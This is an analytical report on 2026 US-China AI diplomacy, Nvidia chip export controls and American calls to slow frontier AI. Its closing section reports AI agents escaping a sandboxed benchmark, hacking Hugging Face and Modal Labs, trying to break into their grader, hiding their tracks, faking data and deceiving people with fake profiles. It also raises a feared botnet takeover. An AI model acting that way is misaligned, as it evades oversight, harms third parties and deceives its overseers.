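Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). In the official Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and make sure it always remains under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reproduces the passage.

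Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence. Later in the interview, he rephrased this as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Reuters' report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, is based on the interview.

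The two versions could lead to quite different wars. If a general approves a bombing campaign and an AI system then picks every target by itself, the campaign meets the second version because a human launched it, but fails the first because the system is making military decisions with nobody involved. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the same question of whether a commander could approve an operation as a whole or would have to confirm each strike. It also says that the Chinese Foreign Ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

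The understanding also appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA. It covers more than the 2024 Lima statement, which was limited to nuclear weapons, but it is weaker in form because both governments published the Lima commitment. Neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted nine days after the meeting. For now, it imposes no obligation that an outsider could check. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide and act faster than an adversary. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. Requiring human involvement does little to reduce that danger if the person has only a few seconds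 to agree.

Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He may have meant the military understanding, the incident channel or something new.

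It is also unclear whether the exchange both governments had promised for November took place as a separate meeting. The Korea Times had taken the promise to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent went to China intending to advance the dialogue, but it is not publicly known how much progress he made with He on the channel.

Trump and Xi planned to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. In early December the preparations were mostly about trade, because the truce was due to end on 10 January and Washington accused Beijing of withholding rare earths. Three American agencies also warned companies that they could lose their assets under new Chinese regulations if they complied with American sanctions or export controls. China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن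 لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

### What the talks displaced

Time spent on talks sets back the US in the AI race only if officials would otherwise have spent it on something that helped more. Economists call the value of the best alternative use of that time its opportunity cost. Suppose Bessent gave twenty hours to AI risk in September. If he would otherwise have spent eighteen of them on tariffs and coal exports and two on chip policy, the talks took only two hours from the AI race. These figures are invented, but anyone who claims that talks use up officials' bandwidth needs to supply real ones, or at least name work that was delayed. The same reasoning applies to meeting time and to political capital, the favours and goodwill that a president can call on.

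Four Americans had a visible part in the diplomacy.

| Official | Part in the AI talks | Other work in the same months | Competitive measures | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent, Treasury Secretary | Proposed the incident channel and announced the Shenzhen understanding | Trade truce, tariff cuts, the new Board of Investment | His department helped draft the November chip curbs | Stanciuc; HeadTopics; Bloomberg |
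| Jamieson Greer, Trade Representative | Joined Bessent in New York | The new Board of Trade | His office joined the December warning to companies | Stanciuc; Sky News Arabia |
| Marco Rubio, Secretary of State | Sat beside Trump in Shenzhen | American diplomacy as a whole | His department helped draft the chip curbs and joined the warning | Bloomberg; Sky News Arabia |
| Michael Kratsios, science adviser | Met China's science minister | G20 principles on emerging technologies, which both countries signed | None reported | Domino Theory |

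The Commerce Department issued the chip curbs on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent and Rubio flanked Trump there, and their departments had helped draft the curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. So two of the departments most involved in courting Beijing had also worked on the season's toughest competitive measure. This doesn't prove that the talks took no effort away from competition, because departments are large and the people who draft a chip rule are seldom the people who brief a secretary for a summit. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that risk talks had crowded competition out.

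AI seems to have taken up a modest share of the summits. In September it was one of eight listed outcomes, although such a list is a poor guide to how long the leaders spent on each. They also discussed Iran, Russia and North Korea, and Trump pressed Xi to increase production of refined fuel. The Shenzhen meeting lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). In his opening remarks Trump raised the Strait of Hormuz, Iran's nuclear programme, the Board of Trade and sales by American farmers. The Chinese account adds drugs, the return of illegal immigrants, online fraud and Taiwan. Even if AI took up a quarter of the scheduled talks in Beijing and Shenzhen, which seems generous, the presidents spent less than fifty minutes on it in total. Their conversation in Shenzhen also continued over a lunch that kept the Russian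 president, Vladimir Putin, waiting, and nobody has published what they discussed there.

The war in Iran demanded far more of the administration's attention than the dialogue did. In September the Heritage Foundation (2026) described Iran as the administration's main national security concern. The war had by then lasted almost seven months, AFP reported in CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. If senior officials lacked time to plan for AI competition with China, the war is a likelier reason than one Sunday of talks.

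Talks with China did not stop the administration from working with American AI companies on their own safety controls, though some of the same staff may have served on both efforts. On 3 December, members of a White House AI task force met representatives of six companies that had signed an accord on these controls. They set a date of 31 December for each company to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

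### The critics' best case

Critics have a stronger argument about the quality of the talks than about the time they took. Finance and trade officials led both sides in New York, and the Treasury's ordinary work does not prepare it to judge what a runaway agent can do. MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended in July that each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts. The working-level teams may have included experts, but neither government put one in charge. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that someone has to evaluate models, define thresholds, reconcile economic with security interests and authorise the next step. Without agencies that can do these things, two presidents' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process".

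The results so far fit that description. Stan (2026) wrote of the Beijing summit in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that "Nothing was signed, and no chips shipped." KJZZ found that Trump's November trip produced few tangible results and mostly agreements to keep talking. McGuire told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the limited outcome of the Washington summit might already be close to the most the relationship can bear, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. If he is right, officials who spend more time on talks will achieve little more.

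This case is serious, but it is hard to reconcile with the complaint about bandwidth. Poor preparation and a lack of specialists are signs of too little attention, so a critic who thinks trade officials dealt with AI on the side cannot easily argue that it consumed their time. The two objections can still be combined, because talks that take little staff time accomplish little, and more productive talks would need the few government specialists who can test a frontier model or trace a smuggled chip. Washington has not yet had to choose between them because it has not set up the staff and procedures to run the channel.

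Those who defend the talks reply that AI was added to meetings that governments were holding for other reasons. China would have hosted APEC in November and the United States the G20 in December regardless of AI, and the approaching end of the trade truce would have brought Bessent and He together in September anyway. On this view, discussing AI only added time to an existing agenda, and a modest benefit would justify that. Even McGuire said that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and build some confidence between them. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit".

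The reply does not account for the time spent preparing. According to Berkowitz, Bessent focused on creating the incident channel during the pre-summit meetings in September, so it was a priority for one of the busiest people in the government for at least a few days. But in the same week, the two sides settled a tariff arrangement covering $30 billion of goods in each direction and put the Board of Trade into operation. There is no public record of what else Bessent might have done with those days.

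It is harder to tell how much political capital the AI channel used. A president can make only so many requests at one meeting, and Trump could have asked Xi for more help with Iran or larger farm purchases instead. But he made those requests as well, and there is no public sign that Xi demanded anything in return for the channel. If the Chinese government had long wanted a dialogue on AI, as McGuire maintains, asking for one would have required little political capital.

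The November chip curbs were late, but the reported reasons were Trump's courtship of Xi and some advisers' doubts. Those are reasons officials might have been unwilling to act, whereas the bandwidth claim is that they lacked time. Outsiders can't tell from a late rule whether officials were reluctant or busy. To find out, a researcher would need officials' calendars, staffing figures for the talks or dated drafts of the rule, and neither government has published any of these. The public evidence is enough to reject the claim that risk talks halted competition, but not to show whether they delayed a particular decision by a week or two.

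## Chip export controls during the 2026 truce

American policy on AI chips for China loosened in 2025, barely moved for most of 2026 and tightened sharply that November. In May 2026, the two governments agreed to start talking about AI risk. Sceptics say engagement muddles export controls because officials put off measures that might spoil a meeting. Chip policy in these months is their best evidence. But the same officials were also protecting a trade truce and preparing for three summits, and the complaint counts against risk talks only if the talks themselves held back some measure.

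### From the H20 to the H200

The first reversal came before the truce. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, had designed a chip called the H20 to fall within the American limits of October 2023 so that it could keep selling to China. In April 2025 the administration stopped those sales by requiring a licence for the H20. In July it promised to grant the licences. Lutnick told Reuters that month that the administration had put the chips into a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. China makes most of the world's rare-earth magnets, and American carmakers and weapons manufacturers depend on Chinese supply. The deal therefore linked chip sales to minerals rather than to AI risk.

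In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an older chip that is much more powerful than the H20. Nvidia had lobbied hard for the change, and the government charges a 25 percent tariff, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What happened in the Situation Room meeting over Nvidia chip export controls?*, which draws on reporting by Axios.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the export controls, turned the decision into regulation on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse a licence with a review of each case. It covers chips below a ceiling on memory bandwidth and another on total processing performance (TPP), the bureau's measure of computing power:

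TPP ≈ trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The ceiling is 21,000.

A seller must certify that its exports will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that American customers need. Its shipments of any one chip, such as the H200, to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the seller must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment in the United States. Nvidia has these chips made mainly in Taiwan, so the testing requirement means they must pass through the United States on the way to China, where the American government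 can charge its tariff before they are sent on.

The bureau justified all this as a way to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI, so the loosest chip decision of the period came with a race-to-win rationale. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, had long argued that selling China less powerful chips would discourage it from developing its own, and by the same account he had largely convinced Trump and Lutnick. Many race-to-win advocates reject that argument, but it does not depend on diplomacy.

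The January rule also kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' operations outside China, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shenzhen than for one in Malaysia. This apparent inconsistency predates the AI dialogue by four months.

### The Entity List and Megaspeed

The Commerce Department stopped adding names to the Entity List in October 2025, the month of the truce. It had still added none by 12 November 2026, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Reuters found in June that the administration was holding off on listing the AI company DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks.

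Existing listings also became easier to evade. As the truce required, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule that applied controls to listed companies' affiliates. The suspension was set to end on 9 November 2026 unless the bureau extended it.

The pause mattered most in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement, quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected the company's sites with Singapore's police.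 The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal inquiry.

According to RedState's *Nvidia China Chip Scandal* (2026), the New York Times reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had stopped his department's investigation after Nvidia intervened. This report and the joint statement could both be true, because one department could drop a case that another then pursued. But the joint statement came from a department under heavy criticism, and it explains why prosecutors took over but not why Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List. The Commerce Department can list a company on much weaker evidence than prosecutors need to prove a crime.

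Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, reported for Axios that Trump had approved action against diversion three times. *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*, a Hindustan Times summary of their account, dates the approvals to May, August and 5 November. In May, officials also circulated a highly classified memo about Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspected of being a Chinese agent.

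The November approval followed an argument in the White House Situation Room. Bessent asked Lutnick why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, and Lutnick replied that he would have to check with the president. The group went to the Oval Office, where Trump called Elon Musk. Musk sided with Bessent, Rubio, Greer and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Lutnick warned that the measures would start a trade war with China, and the others answered that China was already doing what he feared. "Let's get it done," Trump said. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to draw up options. Six days later, the Commerce Department had still not acted.

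This story comes from six unnamed people, and those quoted clearly sided with Bessent. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. Even by the critics' account, Lutnick may not have been defying the president. One official complained that Lutnick had earlier met Trump alone and changed Trump's mind about the limits. If so, Trump was responsible for some of the delay.

### What the rule of 16 November requires

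The rule that finally came out deals with remote access, the use of chips in someone else's data centre. Since October 2023, American controls had barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether this covered renting. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips therefore rented time on them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

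Exporters of advanced chips, or servers that contain them, must now get a licence if they know the equipment is going to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers data centres that provide it to customers based in Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, which TechCrunch put at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

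Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 500 H200s to each of two Chinese companies. Neither company reaches the threshold alone, but the operator has to add up what all such customers receive, and 1,000 chips exceed the threshold at nearly 16 million TPP. Splitting the customers between two sites that share workloads would not help, because the rule counts linked data centres as one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the threshold notably low. Under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that never came into force, companies could have exported more than twice as much without a licence.

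The duties fall on the supplier and the operator alike:

- A supplier must find out who ultimately owns the data centre's customers and keep records of the checks. If the operator can't or won't say, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a violation.
- An operator needs authorisation if it starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold with chips it already has, even if it took no part in importing them. American companies' foreign data centres get no exemption.
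- An operator that was already serving such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions".

An exception covers systems that only recommend products or content to users, such as those of online shops and social media companies. A separate provision requires a licence for any shipment of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers likely routes for diversion. Buyers in these countries with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier reports each transaction monthly. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the bureau will decide applications for both kinds of licence case by case. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates now faces a licence requirement too, and that factories making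 advanced chips need a licence to ship them for designers that the US government has not approved.

The rule restricts exactly the kind of business Megaspeed runs, but it applies to the whole industry and does not name the company. Bessent had asked on 5 November why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, and it was still not listed when the rule came out.

The rule may also be legally vulnerable. For years the bureau had advised companies that selling computing capacity was a service outside its regulations. It had backed a bill that would have let it regulate such sales, but the bill passed the House and never became law. The bureau now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered much of this trade. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes such claims as "significant but contestable". A data centre operator who followed the old advice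 would have a decent argument in court.

The legal confusion began in May 2025, when the bureau announced, after protests from industry and allied governments, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It had no replacement ready, and the gap lasted eighteen months. The gap opened a year before Trump and Xi agreed to discuss AI, and it had little to do with China's wishes.

### The evidence that engagement held controls back

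Sceptics can cite Trump, who said more or less what they suspect. As he left for Asia to meet Xi on the day the rule came out, he told reporters that one view in his team was that "you don't want to insult China". He said of possible action that "you could have a blow-up with China", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*. He added that relations were very good and that he understood both sides. He was describing a disagreement among his advisers and declined to call either view wrong, but he clearly regarded the risk of offending Beijing as a legitimate reason to hold off.

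Reports that Trump's courtship of Xi delayed the rule support the same conclusion. The Los Angeles Times concluded that the delay had given China months to obtain American chips indirectly. It also found that Trump had avoided confronting Xi over the AI race at both of their earlier meetings in 2026. Lutnick's reported objection in the Oval Office also concerned China's reaction.

The timing is consistent with the engagement trap, in which officials put off action because there is always another meeting to protect. Trump first approved action in May, the month of the Beijing summit, but nothing followed. He approved it again in August, a month before Xi was due in Washington, and a third time two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting.

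The way the delay ended also supports the sceptics' case. Huang resigned from Nvidia in the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to the Megaspeed executive. The scandal had hurt Nvidia's share price and drawn Trump's attention, and members of both parties were demanding tougher controls. Without the scandal the rule might still be a draft, so it is poor evidence that Washington can pursue summits and controls at the same time in normal circumstances.

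Together, this is good evidence that the effort to keep relations with China friendly delayed American export controls in 2026, by up to six months if the May approval was a real order. The sceptics are right on this point. An engagement advocate can accept this and still argue that calm relations were worth the delay, because the truce kept rare earths flowing.

### Whether the risk talks caused it

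The relaxations all came before the two governments agreed to hold risk talks.

| Date | Decision on chips | Direction | Distance from the May 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Commerce drops the AI Diffusion Rule without a replacement | Looser | 12 months before |
| July 2025 | Administration promises licences for the H20 | Looser | 10 months before |
| October 2025 | Commerce makes its last additions to the Entity List | Paused | 7 months before |
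| November 2025 | Commerce suspends the affiliates rule | Looser | 6 months before |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to H200 sales | Looser | 5 months before |
| January 2026 | Commerce allows case-by-case licences for the H200 | Looser | 4 months before |
| May and August 2026 | Trump reportedly approves action on diversion, and Commerce takes none | Unchanged | Same month and 3 months after |
| November 2026 | Commerce restricts remote access | Tighter | 6 months after |

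An agreement reached in May 2026 could have influenced earlier decisions only if officials were already expecting it. There is no public evidence that US officials allowed H200 sales to China to bring about talks on AI safety, and Nvidia's lobbying and the 25 percent charge are enough to explain the decision.

The Commerce Department added nobody to the Entity List in the six and a half months between the truce and the Beijing summit, or in the six months after the summit. The risk talks agreed at the summit cannot have started this pause, because it had already begun. They could have prolonged it, since each new reason to keep relations smooth makes a listing less attractive, but the number of listings can't show that effect because it was already zero.

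Other causes are better documented. The United States suspended the affiliates rule as a term of the truce. In the same deal, China suspended the wider rare-earth export controls it had announced on 9 October 2025 for a year, but kept the licensing rules it had introduced that April. The H20 decision followed a similar exchange. China had shown in 2025 that it could disrupt American factories by withholding rare earths, which gives any administration a reason to avoid provoking it, whether or not the two governments are discussing AI.

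Nvidia's influence explains more of the H200 decision than the truce does, and if The New York Times is right, it also explains why one Megaspeed investigation ended. The company stood to earn a great deal from Chinese customers and had access to the people who made the decisions. Trump still considered Huang a friend after the resignation and said he would be open to his return. The government would have faced the same lobbying even if it had no diplomatic contact with Beijing.

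The division within the cabinet explains why so many decisions stalled after Trump had apparently made them. Because the Commerce Department runs export controls, Lutnick and Kessler were able to hold out against most of their colleagues for months. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC several agencies, including his own, had wanted Megaspeed on the list. Lutnick was worried about trade, whether he believed his warning about a trade war or used it to defend a policy he preferred for commercial reasons.

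The division is also the best evidence on whether the risk talks held back export controls. Bessent had the most reason to delay controls to protect the AI dialogue, since he had proposed the incident channel and was about to discuss AI risk with He Lifeng in Shenzhen. Yet he pressed hardest for action, while the reported resistance came from Lutnick and Kessler, who had no visible part in the dialogue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is an official statement from the Commerce Department, which lost the argument, so it does not depend on anonymous sources friendly to Bessent.

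A sceptic could answer that risk talks still contributed indirectly, by making summits more valuable and officials more anxious to protect them. Leaders need something to announce at a summit, and Bessent had ranked the planned AI talks among the three main achievements of the Beijing visit. This is plausible, and an outsider could not easily detect it. But the same argument applies just as well to soybeans and aircraft, which produced larger and more concrete announcements, so a critic who objects to the AI dialogue on these grounds should object more strongly to the rest of the agenda.

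The events of November give another reason to doubt that the talks constrained chip policy. Washington released the rule three days before the Shenzhen summit, and it took effect the day Trump and Xi met. On 17 November Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and a departure from the consensus between the two countries, and promised "necessary measures" in response. Xi still met Trump as planned, and according to Bessent the two leaders reached their understanding about human involvement in military decisions. One summit doesn't establish a pattern, but delaying the rule to save the AI talks would have been unnecessary in this case.

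John Moolenaar, a leading critic of China and the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, also welcomed the rule. He said it would help protect "America's lead in the AI race", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He also said that the most advanced American chips were not for sale to China, which was narrowly accurate, since the H200 is no longer among them.

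### Linkage

If risk talks ever weaken export controls, it will most likely be through linkage. This can be open, as when a Chinese negotiator offers to report AI incidents promptly if Washington doubles the computing threshold for data centres. The American side would then have to weigh the safety benefit against the harm to its competitive position. Linkage can also be tacit. An official might leave a company off the Entity List because the next round of AI talks is three weeks away, even though nobody in Beijing asked for this. Open linkage usually leaves a proposal or an amended rule, while tacit linkage may leave only a file that nobody acted on. Reporters found this kind of inaction in 2026, though the stated reason was trade.

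The administration's defence has been to keep chip rules out of the talks. Greer said the September session in New York excluded export controls, and officials repeated before Shenzhen that the rules were not negotiable. Remler expected the Chinese delegation to raise them anyway, as it had in Geneva in 2024. American negotiators can listen to a complaint without conceding anything. Whether they continue to do so will depend partly on how much they come to want from the talks.

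The separation was never complete on the American side either. One official told the Los Angeles Times that Bessent planned to raise the Nvidia affair in his own meetings in China, although Trump was not expected to mention it to Xi. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and government at Harvard, doubted that Beijing would welcome a discussion that drew attention to its spying or endangered its supply networks. Complaining about smuggling is different from bargaining over the rules, but it brings up chips in meetings that also cover AI safety. Bessent and He also handle trade, and only their own discipline stops either man from offering a concession on one subject for progress on another. A successor to Bessent might be less disciplined or care less about chips.

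The government could hide linkage most easily in its licensing decisions. The November rule lets the bureau decide each application on its merits and judge what counts as "significant" computing power for existing data centres. Individual licence decisions are normally confidential, so the government could give China some relief without changing the rule. Outsiders might learn of it only from its effects, such as a data centre in Malaysia keeping its Chinese customers.

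The trade truce is due to end on 10 January 2027, public comments on the rule close on 19 January, and existing data centres need their licences by 17 February. If Washington softens the rule in those weeks, race-to-win advocates will probably blame engagement in general, but what China gives in return would show which kind of engagement was responsible. If China sent new shipments of rare earths, the concession would be part of the trade truce. If China instead made a promise on incident reporting or model testing, it would be the first clear case of the United States trading chips for risk talks.

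## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI

In the summer of 2026, while Washington and Beijing were arranging talks on AI risk, many Americans began calling for slower AI development. Most of the pressure came from people who worked at American AI companies and were alarmed by the behaviour of their own systems. The talks therefore do not seem to have been its main source, although the timing fits the race-to-win advocates' fear that talks invite pressure to slow down.

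### The break-ins and the pauses

In July OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI agents can attack real software. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sealed test environment, but they exploited a previously unknown flaw in one of its servers, gained wider permissions and reached a machine with internet access. They then concluded that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, which draws on OpenAI's account. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

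OpenAI had not noticed the break-in until Hugging Face told it. METR, which evaluates AI models, published an investigation on 26 August. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the agents had sacrificed copies of themselves so the group could succeed, and had tried to break into the program grading them. Anthropic had a similar incident, in which its agents set up fake profiles to deceive people. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of agents hiding their tracks, faking data or writing instructions to free themselves from the company's constraints, the Los Angeles Times reported.

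OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause model training. He later told a podcast that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. Anthropic announced its own slowdown on 30 November. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and it is delaying pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, on its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026) points out in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require. OpenAI paused because of the break-in, and Anthropic slowed down because its models increasingly help to build their successors, reasons unrelated to diplomacy.

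### What the employees and Amodei asked for

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. One count, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the signatories at only about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff.

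The employees asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI research done by AI. They wanted the ability to slow down later but did not call for an immediate slowdown. They did not mention China, though they wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

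Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that openness at home would not solve an international race, and that governments also needed a way to coordinate and to verify what each was doing. Another comment in Mowshowitz's collection, apparently by Dean Ball of OpenAI, suggested starting with only the United States and China, since other countries would follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

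Pressure to slow down grew in September. On the 9th, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew 170 million views within days, according to Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Three days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available then.

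Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Some of these agreements could be legally difficult, so the companies would need government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

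The last of these steps involves China. The New Indian Express describes Amodei's proposal as a ladder of four levels, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, modelled on SALT, the American–Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles. The ban would forbid one use of AI and need not delay any company, whereas a speed limit would delay all of the leading ones. According to the blog post *Silly* (2026), Amodei hoped Trump and Xi could agree on the ban when they met in September, but thought a speed limit would be "very difficult" because of the military incentives.

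Amodei did not want the United States to make technology concessions in return. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insisted a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and that he supported restrictions on chips and chipmaking tools and action against distillation. In November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States should coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls". He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, even though a full pause was the top level of his own ladder. Anthropic was one of the two leading companies and was preparing to go public when he first wrote, and rules that slow every company down could protect the leaders.

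### Trump's refusals

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's proposal within 48 hours. Within 72 hours Trump had called the fear of AI a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He wrote that the only protection anyone needed from runaway AI was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and accused China of stirring up American opposition to data centres. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) gives a simpler version of Trump's objection, which is that the United States is ahead and must not lose its lead.

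The administration did accept some oversight. Over the summer, officials alarmed by the latest models came to support a loose federal framework for their release. On 29 September six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei later wrote that it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord's reported terms do not limit the pace of development, so Trump could support it while still opposing a slowdown.

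### How talks could lead to a slowdown

Talks could push the United States towards slower development in several ways. Beijing could ask for limits on American companies. Americans who already want limits could cite the talks as support. If the other subjects are deadlocked, negotiators who need something to announce could settle on a limit. The two governments could also agree on a definition of dangerous AI that later requires a company to stop training.

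The public record of the 2026 talks contains no Chinese request for a slowdown, but Beijing could make a case for one. Chinese diplomats already argue that the United States is driving the most dangerous advances in AI, and they could cite the Hugging Face attack as an example. Some Chinese officials may also sincerely want limits. In September Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, warned that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control, and an American official told the Los Angeles Times that this reflected private thinking in Xi's government. That fear might well lead Beijing to ask Washington to be more careful. So far, though, Chinese officials' most consistent known request has been for looser chip controls, which would let China speed up.

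Americans who want limits on AI see the talks with China as a way to get them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. The same recommendations ask Congress to make sure companies can build data centres in the United States, so the institute isn't hostile to American AI development. Connor Leahy, who wants mutual monitoring, wants Washington to put superintelligence on the agenda. On the eve of Xi's visit, Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, used the summit as an occasion to argue for American guardrails. He sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for them.

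These campaigns did not need talks with China to give them an opening, although sceptics can say that talks provide one. In March 2023, eight months before Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to discuss AI, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause. In June 2026 Anthropic urged the major AI companies to consider a coordinated pause, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. By then Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks, so a sceptic could argue that their agreement encouraged the company and the employees who signed the July letter. The signatories said they were motivated by the possibility that companies were close to automating AI research. They presented their request as building on existing efforts to monitor new models, and did not mention the planned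 dialogue.

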